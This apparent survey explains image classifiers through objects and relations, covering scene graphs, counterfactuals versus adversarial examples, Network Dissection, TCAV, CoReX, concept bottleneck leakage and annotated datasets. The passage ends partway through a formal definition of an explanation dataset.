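# Explaining image models in terms of objects and relations

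## What it means to explain an image model with objects and relations

An image model takes a picture as a grid of numbers and computes an output from it, most often a class label such as "bedroom" or "teapot". Most image models are neural networks, which contain millions of numbers with no human-readable labels. Explainable AI is the field that looks for ways to explain to people why a model produced its output. One branch explains outputs in terms of the objects in a picture and the relations between them, which are terms people already use when they talk about pictures.

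An explanation in terms of objects and relations uses only symbols, such as "man", "bike" and "riding", that stand for what the picture shows. The model usually computes without these symbols, so an explanation can be right about the picture but wrong about the model. Parts of the literature don't clearly distinguish between the two kinds of accuracy.

### One photograph in four forms

In *Choose your Data Wisely*, Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) set up the task of sorting photographs, such as one of a man in a helmet riding a bike on a street, into "driver" and "pedestrian". They chose this task because a list of objects cannot solve it. They gathered 190 web photographs of people riding bicycles or motorbikes and 69 of people with parked ones, and sorted them by hand. Because the classifier was a group of people and not a neural network, we know fairly well what the right explanation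 is.

As pixels, the photograph is a list of brightness values, 150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The list contains whatever a classifier depends on, but no single value means anything to a person, and "man" corresponds to thousands of values that all change when he moves slightly to the left.

A heatmap colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. On the cyclist, it might highlight the man's legs and the bike frame, but this wouldn't show whether the model was responding to the bike, the jeans or the act of riding. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) argue in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* that heatmaps are not expressive enough when colour, texture and shape coincide in one region, or when the arrangement of parts defines the class. In their example, a model has to tell a teapot from a vase. Both may have a handle and painted flowers, and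 the explanation the researchers want is "the spout is right of the handle", though they concede that this holds only for teapots that point to the right.

A person can read a list of the objects in a photograph, such as man, helmet, bike and street, and a program can compare it with the list for another photograph. But the list is the same whether the man is riding the bike with the helmet on or standing beside the parked bike with the helmet in his hand, even though the correct class is different. A set of names also doesn't record how many of each object there are. Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Structure Your Data* that the set is therefore the same for a single rider and a street full of riders.

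A scene graph adds the relations. For the rider it might hold three statements:

- (man, riding, bike)
- (man, wearing, helmet)
- (bike, on, street)

The man beside the parked bike can be described with the relations (man, standing beside, bike) and (man, holding, helmet). Relations like these let the description express the difference between a "driver" and a "pedestrian". The order of the objects in a relation also matters. Chang, Ren and colleagues (2021) report in *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs* that some prediction methods neglect this order and can end up with a car sitting inside a dog.

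The graph still leaves out anything it has no word for, such as the blur behind a moving bike, the low sun or the height of the camera. If a classifier depends on the blur, no graph limited to these words can include the reason for its output. Someone could also write the whole graph without running the classifier, whereas a heatmap, despite its faults, is computed from the model.

### The basic terms

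A *concept* is a named property of an image that people can recognise, such as an object, a part, an attribute or a relation. The *vocabulary* is the list of concept names that explanations may use. It can be fixed or open, and it can include a hierarchy in which, for example, every dog is also an animal. Its *granularity* is how finely it divides things. For example, "vehicle", "bike" and "racing bike" may all fit the same patch of an image.

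Chang and colleagues define a *scene graph* as a directed graph SG = (O, R, E). O is the set of objects, each with a category, such as helmet, and a set of attributes, such as red. R is the set of relations, and E, the set of edges, is a subset of O × R × O. An edge and the two objects it connects form a *triple* of subject, predicate and object. The *predicate* is the name of the relation, such as "riding". With n objects there are up to n × n edges, far more than people record, so a missing triple may mean either that the relation does not hold or that nobody recorded it.

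A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would alter the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea into machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with examples such as telling a refused loan applicant that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan with £45,000. For the cyclist, the corresponding explanation is that replacing *riding* with *standing beside* would change the output to *pedestrian*.

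Dervakos and colleagues make this precise with an *explanation dataset*, a collection of images that have symbolic descriptions and can also be run through the classifier. Their counterfactual explanation for an image a pairs another image c from the collection, which the classifier already puts in the desired class, with a set of edits (insertions, deletions and replacements) that turns the description of a into the description of c. They choose the c whose description has the smallest edit distance from that of a.

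### Accurate, faithful, useful

An explanation of this kind can be good in three respects, any one of which can fail while the other two hold. *Description accuracy* is how well the symbols match what the image shows. *Faithfulness* is how well the explanation matches what the model's output depends on. *Usefulness* is how well a person can use the explanation for a particular task, such as predicting the model's next output or catching a mistake.

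Suppose a classifier depends only on whether someone is riding, and the explanation is "driver, because the man is riding the bike". If the graph behind the explanation wrongly contains (man, wearing, hat), it fails on description accuracy. The explanation is still true of the classifier, and a reader can still use it to predict how the classifier will label the next photograph.

Now suppose the explanation stays the same, except that the hat is corrected to a helmet, and the classifier is changed to one that depends on helmets. If nearly all riders in the photographs wear helmets and almost nobody else does, a reader who believes the classifier depends on "riding" will predict almost every output correctly. The explanation is still false of the model, and the reader will predict wrongly when a cyclist has no helmet.

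An explanation can be accurate but not useful. For example, it could give the correctly measured effect on the output of each of sixty triples in a correct graph, but nobody could predict from it what the classifier will do next.

The original experiment comes close to the helmet case, which is the worrying one. Dervakos and colleagues computed which edits most often lead from "pedestrian" photographs to "driver" ones. Adding "ride wheeled vehicle" came first by a very large margin, but adding "wear helmet" and removing "wear hat" also ranked high. Judging by their account of the two classes, the photographs were sorted by hand according to whether people were riding. Riders tend to wear helmets, but putting a helmet on a pedestrian would not have changed the photograph's class.

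Dimitriou and colleagues repeated the experiment with full graphs, and the additions included (man, on, bike) and (helmet, on, head). They count these edits as verified because they agree with the common-sense knowledge that people wear helmets when they ride. We can use common sense to confirm that the edits describe cyclists, but not to determine which of them the classification depends on.

Models that write their own explanations have the same problem. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, to justify their answers. They then edited the object or attribute that the model had cited and asked again. One model had cited the strings of a racket. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. The best of the six, Gemini 2.5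 Flash, scored 0.60 for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues stress that even a pass means only that this edit exposed no inconsistency.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Searching for a small change in an image's pixels directly, without the symbols, tends to return an *adversarial example*, a change that people cannot see and that flips the output. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, still describe the standard gradient-based methods as prone to this. Work with objects and relations relies on the explanation of this problem that Browne and Swift (2020) give in *Semantics and explanation*.

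They start from the mathematics. Let f be a classifier, x an input with f(x) = y, and d a measure of distance between inputs. Both the method for finding counterfactual explanations and the method for building adversarial examples solve the same problem:

find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y.

When x is a loan application, the solution is a sentence about income, but when x is a photograph, it is a faint speckle. Why is the first an explanation and the second an attack?

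Wachter and colleagues offered two answers. The first was that research on adversarial examples uses the wrong distance measure, one that favours tiny changes to many values, while a good explanation changes few. Browne and Swift reply that some attacks alter only a single pixel, a change that is visible and as sparse as possible but still explains nothing. The second answer was that adversarial images do not come from the space of real images, so they do not describe possible worlds. Browne and Swift respond by citing adversarial images that still fool models after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

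Having rejected both answers, they conclude that the difference lies in the meaning of the values that change. An applicant understands what income is, but nobody can interpret the redness of a single pixel, and the factors a person would cite are scattered across pixel space. The computation is the same in both cases, since a vector of pixel values and a vector of meaningful features are the same kind of mathematical object. On this view, the methods for explaining neural networks already exist and lack only meaningful units to work on. This justifies running a counterfactual search over triples instead of pixels.

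Dimitriou and colleagues overstate the argument when they write that Browne and Swift "formally prove" their point. The shared optimisation problem is formal, but the rest of the argument works by eliminating two rivals.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because for any 3 there is some nearest image that it labels as a 9. He also describes a loan applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she owns. This change is an attack even though "number of pets" is a readable feature.

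Freiesleben seems to me to be right about the definition. Browne and Swift are left with a claim about communication, that people cannot understand a reason given in units without meaning. That claim is enough to justify a symbolic layer, but it doesn't show whether the layer is true of the model.

An adversarial example is faithful to the model because someone changed the pixels, ran the model, and saw the output flip. Replacing pixels with triples makes an explanation more meaningful, but can make this test impossible. The test still works in the loan case because income is itself an input, so one can change the figure and run the model again. "Riding" is not an input to an image classifier, so one cannot change it directly in the same way.

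In an example from Dervakos and colleagues, a classifier labels an image of an animal in a forest "wild animal", and the counterfactual replaces the forest with a bedroom with the aim of changing the label to "domestic animal". They acknowledge that they cannot know whether the altered image would get that label, because they cannot edit the image's pixels and feed the result to the classifier. Their method does guarantee that some other real photograph, already in the target class, fits the edited description. The two photographs also differ in ways that the descriptions leave out.

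They argue that moving to symbols leaves the data as the only source of error, where errors are easier to find. Their argument covers a wrong or lopsided description, but not the untested step from the edited description back to the model. Differences that do get into the description can also mislead. Freiesleben warns that if a counterfactual is not the closest one available, an irrelevant difference (gender, in his loan example) can look like a cause.

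A model may also classify images for reasons that no vocabulary has a name for. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the class well but that people cannot make sense of. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these patterns should be called features, but it also describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans. If the vocabulary contains only men and bikes, the explanation of a classifier that relies on such patterns will still be about men and bikes.

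Browne and Swift partly concede the point. They imagine an explanation based on a hidden neuron that responds to hubcaps, and call the example contrived. One of the real neurons they discuss responds to cats, foxes and cars. They write that no one has consistently shown that the kind of meanings they need exist inside networks.

### What a builder has to decide

Anyone who builds such an explanation faces six decisions, roughly in this order, because each narrows the ones after it.

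1. **Where the symbols sit.** They can stand beside the model and describe only its inputs, as in the cyclist experiment. A method can also read them out of the model's hidden layers, or the designer can build them in so that the output has to pass through them.
2. **Who or what supplies the labels.** People can write them, or a trained scene graph generator can predict them. Dervakos and colleagues used a generator for the cyclists because the relations in the human-annotated data they knew were few and inconsistent.
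3. **Which names to allow, and how fine.** "Ride wheeled vehicle" covers bicycles and motorbikes at once. The same team kept cars out of the task, since a predicate like "driving" would simply have repeated the name of the class.
4. **How much structure to keep.** A plain list of objects is cheap to compare and loses who is riding what. A full graph keeps it, at a computational cost that grows steeply with the size of the graph.
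5. **How to test faithfulness.** For the cyclist this could mean taking the helmet out of the picture, running the classifier again and seeing whether "driver" survives.
6. **How to test usefulness.** People read the explanations and then predict the classifier's output on photographs they have not seen, preferably with a few bareheaded riders among them.

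## Deciding where the symbolic layer sits: beside the model, read from it, or built into it

A builder can place the symbols beside the model, read them from its hidden layers, or build them into it. This choice determines how much access to the model the builder needs and what claims the explanation can support.

### Beside the model

In the cyclist experiment, Dervakos and colleagues described the photographs and observed only which pile each one went into. The same method works for a neural network that a company offers only over the internet, since the builder needs only its outputs.

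Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, use a simple version of this as a baseline. They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, and a separate collection of photographs in which people had labelled the objects. For each type of scene they fitted a formula that tries to reproduce the network's output from the labels alone:

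score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

Here cᵢ is 1 if object i is in the picture and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. A penalty on the weights keeps the list of objects short. A formula like this is a *surrogate*, a simple function of the concepts meant to reproduce a model's output.

For one photograph that the network classified as a bedroom, the surrogate has 37 terms, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. The positive weight for sky is surprising. Perhaps the bedrooms in the collection tend to have a window in view (a windowpane has a weight of +0.8), but the weights can't show whether the network responds to the sky, the window or neither.

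More labels of the same kind would not fix this, because the fit uses only the labels and the outputs. Any two models with the same outputs on the collection get the same explanation, however differently they compute. The builder can claim only that certain objects accompany a certain output in these photographs, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that even this can change when one collection is swapped for another.

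### Matching single units to labelled regions

Saying more requires looking inside the network. Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer has many units, or filters. Each unit scans the whole image and produces a coarse grid of numbers, called its *activation map*, with high values where the unit responds strongly.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compare these high values with regions that people have labelled. They merged several datasets into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies. The method has three steps.

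1. Run every image through the network and find, for each unit k, the threshold Tₖ that its activation aₖ exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, so that P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image x and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. They form the unit's active region, Mₖ(x).
3. Compare the active region with L꜀(x), the region labelled with concept c, by dividing their overlap by their combined area:

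IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The sums run over all images with labels of the relevant kind. If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, wheels occupy 1,500, and the two regions share 500, the score is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04, and they name the unit after its best-scoring concept. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank against each other.

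People mostly agreed with the method's labels in the deeper layers. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer of one scene classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human ones.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special. They applied a random rotation to a layer's 256 units, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Yet a network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives the same outputs as the original. The lack of a wheel detector is therefore no evidence that a network ignores wheels. The method also can't show that a network with a wheel detector uses wheels, because it doesn't take the network's output into account.

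The method also can't find a concept that nobody labelled. Broden has no labels for relations, and Bau and colleagues dropped positional words such as "left" and "top" when they merged the labels. For the cyclist, Network Dissection might find a unit for wheels and another for people, but it can't find one for *riding*.

### Measuring the output's sensitivity to a concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) allow a concept to span many units and relate it to the network's output. They call their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user defines a concept by collecting example pictures, such as pictures of striped things, and adds a set of random pictures. In one of their experiments, 30 examples were enough. The network turns each picture into a list of activations at some layer l, and a linear classifier learns to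 separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The *concept activation vector* v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

The next step is to ask how the score for a class, such as "zebra", would change if the activations moved a little in that direction. Let f(x) be the activations for image x at the chosen layer, and h the rest of the network, which turns activations into the zebra score. The sensitivity is

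S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Suppose the layer has only two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and the stripe direction is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score by about 0.4 times the size of the step.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. Because the TCAV score uses only the sign of S, a concept that slightly raises the model's zebra score in every picture gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as one that decides the class.

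They tested the method in a setting where the right answer was roughly known. They wrote class names into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where accuracy would drop if a network had relied on the words rather than the picture. The TCAV scores were consistent with the results. For cucumbers, the score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the accuracy on photographs without captions.

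In a medical test of TCAV, a network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2, and the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would want the model to give that sign less weight.

The scores are less stable than these examples suggest. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that a score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next just because the random pictures differ. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of random pictures N grows. The TCAV score may not stabilize, though, because if S is zero for some images, a tiny change in the vector can make it positive or negative, however large N is. Averaging over several independent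 runs helps.

Wenkmann and Garreau also summarise earlier findings that the direction for a concept changes from layer to layer, overlaps with the directions of related concepts, and depends on where in the image the concept appears. The dependence on position makes relations harder to explain, because a bike on the left and a bike on the right may have different directions regardless of what is next to them. *GCAV* (2025) uses a single framework across layers to address the differences between them, and reports steadier scores.

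Steadier scores don't help if the method measures the wrong thing, and Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that it often does. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs that never contained the outline of a microscope lens, so it can't have learned to rely on this artefact. They then pasted the outline into the photographs used for the audit, more and more often on melanomas. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a layer's activations. The more closely the outline was associated with melanoma, the more importance the probe gave it, up to 12% of the total over all concepts. Two scores based on concept activation vectors were high throughout. The outline was visible in the photographs, so it left traces in the activations, which the methods wrongly counted as reliance.

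Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class, and how much no concept on the list explains. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens, which the network had not learned. When Rane and colleagues trained other networks with the lens in up to 90% of melanoma images, its share of the output score rose from about zero to 43%.

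Early layers contained the lens in both the clean and the affected networks. The clean network filtered it out a few layers before the output, but the affected one kept it to the end. So some of the variation between layers that *GCAV* smooths away may be worth keeping.

ICON still makes large errors. In simulated images with known answers, it put about 34% of the importance on the wrong concepts in one hidden layer and 22% in the next, compared with 52% and 39% for the best alternative methods. ICON is also linear, so a large unexplained share can mean either that the vocabulary is missing a concept or that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly.

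### Adding relations to the concepts

An obvious way to test whether a network has learned a relation between two concepts is to check whether they are active together. In *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN*, Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo start with the concepts that Network Dissection finds and look up how they are related in a commonsense knowledge graph, a large database of facts such as "a wheel is part of a bicycle". They then run photographs that show the relation through the network. If the filters for both concepts are among the ten most active, they conclude that the network has probably learned the relation. This test validated 8% of the class-level candidates for a dataset of human actions and 2% for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

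The test detects a wheel and a bicycle, but not that one is part of the other. A photograph of a man riding a bike passes as easily as one of a man standing beside his bike, although relations were supposed to capture that difference. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo acknowledge that a deeper investigation is needed to determine how well a network has learned the relations.

CoReX, the method that Finzel and colleagues built for cases like the teapot and the vase, takes the positions of the concepts into account. It works backwards from the output. Each unit j in a layer has a relevance Rⱼ, and passes it down to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

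Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to j. By doing this for one filter at a time, CoReX finds how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed to "teapot", and from which part of the image.

CoReX treats filters whose relevance exceeds a threshold as concepts. A person can name them by looking at the images in which they contributed most. CoReX draws a polygon around each concept's region and computes spatial relations from the polygons. For example, the spout is "right of" the handle if the spout's centre is further right.

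Finally, a program learns logical rules from the concepts and relations, a technique known as inductive logic programming. Its positive examples are the images that the network labelled as teapots, whether or not the network was right, and its negative examples are the images labelled as vases. It searches for rules that cover the positive examples and none of the negative ones. One such rule is

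is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).

In words, image A is a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle and both parts contributed positively to the output. The rules are again a surrogate for the network, and they agreed with it on 98.6% to 100% of images across the datasets. The rule learner searches partly for this agreement, so the more interesting evidence comes from interfering with the network.

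Finzel and colleagues switched off filters in the network and measured its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. One of their datasets contains faces whose eyes, nose and mouth are either in their natural places or shuffled. Switching off 164 irrelevant filters left the score on the training images at 0.99. Switching off the 44 filters in the rules as well lowered it to 0.30, which shows that the network needed the concepts in the rules to classify these faces.

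But teapots, the leading example used by Finzel and colleagues, failed the test. The score was a perfect 1.00 with the irrelevant filters off, and it stayed at 1.00 when the filters in the rules were turned off as well. The network could apparently tell teapots from vases without the filters that the rules describe as spout and handle, presumably because other filters carried enough information. Finzel and colleagues concede that their hypothesis may not hold here, but they regard the results overall as strong support for it.

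Switching off the spout also doesn't test the relation, because it removes the spout rather than moving it to the left. CoReX lets a user forbid a concept or relation in the rules. When Finzel and colleagues forbade one that involved an artefact at the image border, the program found other rules for all the images except one outlier, but the network didn't change. The shuffled faces offer some indirect evidence about relations. Both classes contain the same features, so a network that separates them must respond somehow to their arrangement. We don't yet know whether it uses anything like "eyes above mouth" to do so.

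### Building the concepts into the model

A *concept bottleneck model* avoids the search for concepts by making the network compute them. It has two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = h(ĉ)

The first stage, g, turns the image x into a list of concept scores ĉ, such as 0.9 for "helmet". The second stage, h, computes the class ŷ from the scores alone. To train the two stages, the builder needs images labeled with both the concepts and the class.

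No surrogate is necessary because the output depends on the concept scores. A user can also change a score and run the second stage again. This works even for *riding*, which is not an input to an ordinary image classifier.

An ordinary bottleneck has one score per concept for the whole image, so it doesn't record who is riding what. A *relational bottleneck* first finds the objects and then scores predicates for ordered pairs of them. The second stage could then apply a rule to these scores, such as "driver, if there is some person i and some bike j such that i is riding j".

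Suppose a photograph shows a man, a woman and one bike. The model scores both people at 0.95 for "person" and the bike at 0.9 for "bike". It scores (man, riding, bike) at 0.8 and (woman, riding, bike) at 0.1. If the second stage multiplies the three scores for each person-bike pair and keeps the highest result, the man's pair gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68 and the woman's about 0.09. The output for "driver" is therefore 0.68, and the explanation is the man's pair. If a user sets the man's *riding* score to zero, the output drops to 0.09.

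The drawback is the number of scores. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, so 20 predicates require 1,800 scores for a single image, most of which nobody has labelled. If the first stage fails to detect the bike, no pair can include it and the rule can't apply.

### Concept leakage

The second stage of a bottleneck model receives a number for each concept, such as 0.93 for "helmet". That number may carry information that has nothing to do with helmets, a problem called *concept leakage*, so the model may not be deciding from its concepts alone.

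For example, a set of 100 photographs might show 50 drivers and 50 pedestrians, all on a street, and the vocabulary might have only two concepts, "helmet" and "street". Forty of the drivers and ten of the pedestrians wear helmets. Someone who knew only the true values of the two concepts would do best by calling everyone with a helmet a driver and everyone else a pedestrian, which is right for 80 of the 100 photographs.

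Suppose a trained bottleneck model scores every helmet correctly, as exactly 1 or 0. For "street" it gives 0.99 when someone is riding and 0.90 when nobody is. Both scores round to 1, so by the usual measure its concept predictions are perfect. But the second stage can classify all 100 photographs correctly by putting a cut-off at 0.95 on the street score. Training the two stages together encourages this, because it adjusts the first stage to reduce the second stage's errors.

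*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that has the true concepts:

Λ = max(ACC(model) − ACC(best from true concepts), 0)

In the example, Λ = 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20. The explanation for every driver would be "because of the street", which is useless. If a user correctly sets the score to 1 because each photograph shows a street, the model calls all 100 people drivers and its accuracy falls to 50%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns of this effect, since a human correction carries only the meaning of the concept and removes any other information the score held.

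Λ can also miss leakage. A model whose predictions depended entirely on the decimals of the street score, but were right for only 75 photographs, would have a Λ of zero. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures that don't depend on accuracy exceeding the ceiling. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the class than its true value does, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It takes the information that the two predicted scores share, subtracts what the two true values share, and averages the result over all pairs. Here, the street score carries one bit about the class where its true value carries none, and the helmet score carries nothing extra, so concept-task leakage is half a bit. The street and helmet scores share about 0.28 bits, although their true values share none.

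### How far the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the second stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such hard bottlenecks as an ad hoc limit on the information that passes through. In the example, the street score becomes 1 for everyone, and a second stage trained on the rounded scores is back at 80%. The first stage could still leak information by marking "street" as absent for some pedestrians, but that would produce a wrong concept label, which a user can check.

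Other designs try to keep the accuracy. Concept embedding models replace each score with a vector, which leaves more room for stray information, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* says they tend to amplify leakage. *Measuring What Matters* also found more leakage, though from a single training run per design. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for the ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for the concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version.

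An energy-based bottleneck, which scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a class fit together, had almost no leakage, at 0.002. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists this design among those that reduce leakage. However, *Measuring What Matters* attributes the low score to the model predicting the class from the image and not from its concepts. The model therefore lacks the one property that justified using a bottleneck, which is that its decisions depend on the concepts.

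The survey also reports a proposal to add unnamed concepts, on the theory that models leak because the bottleneck is too narrow for the information they need to pass on. This at least moves the extra information to where users can see that it is unnamed, but part of every decision may then depend on units that nobody can interpret.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead fixes in advance which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class, and reports that this reduces leakage. In the example, a builder could forbid "street" from influencing "driver", but the helmet score could still influence "driver", and its decimals could carry the same information.

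None of these remedies adds the missing concept to the vocabulary. The 20 points of accuracy in the example depend on whether someone is riding, which neither concept encodes. If "riding" were on the list, the true concepts would allow 100% accuracy, and leakage could not raise it further.

### The placements compared

| Placement | Model access needed | Labels needed | Claim supported | Typical failure |
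|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Outputs only | Objects or triples for each image in the collection | These symbols go along with this output in this collection | A correlated symbol, such as the helmet, gets the credit |
| Read from it: Network Dissection | Activations of every unit | Regions marked pixel by pixel | This unit responds where people see this concept | The output doesn't depend on the unit |
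| Read from it: TCAV | Activations and gradients | Example images for each concept, plus random images | A small step towards the concept raises or lowers the class score | The score changes with the random images, the layer or correlated concepts |
| Read from it: CoReX | Activations and weights, with the ability to switch off filters | Names for the filters, which a person can add afterwards | The rules reproduce the outputs, and the network needs the concepts if switching them off hurts it | The relation fits the outputs, but nobody has changed it in the image |
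| Built in: concept bottleneck | Control over training | Concepts and class for each training image | The output depends only on the concept scores | The scores leak information that the names don't cover |
| Built in: relational bottleneck | Control over training | Objects, predicates for pairs, and class | The output depends only on scores for particular objects and pairs | Leakage, and objects that the first stage misses |

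## Taking objects and relations from human-annotated datasets

Almost every method so far needs images whose contents people have labelled. Labelling is slow, so researchers usually reuse a dataset that another team built for a different purpose, such as training object detectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that researchers have chosen datasets almost entirely based on which ones have labels.

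### The main datasets

Visual Genome, which Ranjay Krishna and colleagues published in 2017, is the best-known source of labelled relations. Paid online workers drew boxes around regions of a photograph and wrote a short description of each region, such as "man riding a red bike". Other workers then picked out the objects (man, bike), the attributes (red) and the relations (riding). The workers chose their own words, and an object got a label only if somebody chose to mention it.

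GQA, which Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning published in 2019, is a variant of Visual Genome for testing systems that answer questions about pictures. They cleaned up the graphs, reduced the vocabulary and added spatial relations such as "to the left of", which a program can compute from the boxes.

COCO, from 2014, uses a fixed list of everyday objects that includes bicycles but not helmets. Workers first said which types of object on the list a photograph contained, then marked each instance, then traced its outline.

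Broden, the merged dataset that Network Dissection uses, takes its objects and parts from ADE20k and Pascal. Its materials and textures come from OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. A single expert labelled ADE20k, so the names in it are more consistent than crowdworkers' names would be.

CUB contains photographs of 200 species of bird. Workers marked parts such as the beak and chose attributes from a list of 312. The original concept bottleneck model used only the 112 attributes that are common in at least ten species.

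| Dataset | Photographs | Labels | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | Over 108,000 | Objects and attributes, in the workers' own words | Those that workers wrote down |
| GQA | About 113,000 | Objects and attributes, from a smaller vocabulary | Visual Genome's, cleaned up, plus computed positions |
| COCO | About 328,000 | Outlines of objects from a fixed list | None |
| ADE20k, as used in Broden | 19,733 | Outlines of objects and parts | None between separate objects |
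| Pascal, as used in Broden | 10,103 | Outlines of objects and parts | None between separate objects |
| CUB | 11,788 | Parts and attributes of one bird | None between separate objects |

### Preparing the labels

Raw labels need some work before a program can compare one photograph with another. The usual steps are:

1. Correct the spelling and merge synonyms, so that "guy" becomes "man" and "bicycle" becomes "bike".
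2. Link each name to an entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and records which meanings are kinds of others. A program can then work out that a bike is a vehicle. It also has to choose the right meaning, since a "mouse" can be an animal or a computer accessory.
3. Remove duplicate boxes.
4. Build a graph, if the dataset has none.

Duplicate boxes can split one object's relations between two nodes. Suppose two workers label the same cyclist, and one writes (guy, riding, bicycle) and the other (man, wearing, helmet). Each draws a box of 80,000 pixels around him, and the boxes share 72,000 pixels, so their overlap divided by their combined area is 72,000 / 88,000 ≈ 0.82. After "guy" is replaced with "man", the boxes have the same name and nearly the same position, so the builder can merge them into one node and attach both relations to it.

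If the builder skips this step, the graph represents one man as two, one who rides and another who wears a helmet. A comparison with a photograph of a single rider will then suggest deleting a man. Overlapping boxes alone don't show that two annotations refer to the same object, because a rider's box also overlaps with the bike's. A shared name alone isn't enough either, because a photograph may show two men.

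CUB has no graphs, so Dimitriou and colleagues built them from its lists. They put a node for the bird in the centre, connected it to each of its parts with a "has" edge, and connected each part to its attributes with edges named after the type of attribute. For example, a bird's graph might contain the triples (bird, has, beak) and (beak, shape, cone).

The CUB graphs have 28.5 nodes and 27.5 edges on average. Every node is connected to the bird, either directly or through a part, so with one fewer edge than nodes, the graphs are trees. Their edges record only which part belongs to the bird and which attribute belongs to which part. Doing well on CUB therefore shows that a method can handle attributes grouped by part, but not that it can tell a man riding a bike from a man standing beside one.

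### The formal definition of an explanation dataset

Dervakos and colleagues define an explanation dataset in terms of description logic, a formal language for stating facts about things and categories. They start with a vocabulary of names for individual things, concepts and relations. Some of the individual things are *exemplars*, which stand for whole pictures. If EN is the set of exemplars and D is the set of inputs that the classifier accepts, an explanation dataset is a pair

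E = ⟨M, K⟩, with M: EN → D and K = ⟨T, A⟩.

M maps each exemplar to something the classifier can process, in this case the pixels of a photograph. K is a knowledge base with two parts. T contains general statements, such as Bike ⊑ Vehicle, which means that every bike is a vehicle. A contains statements about particular things. For a photograph p of a man riding a bike, A might contain

Exemplar(p), depicts(p, m), depicts(p, b), Man(m), Bike(b), riding(m, b).

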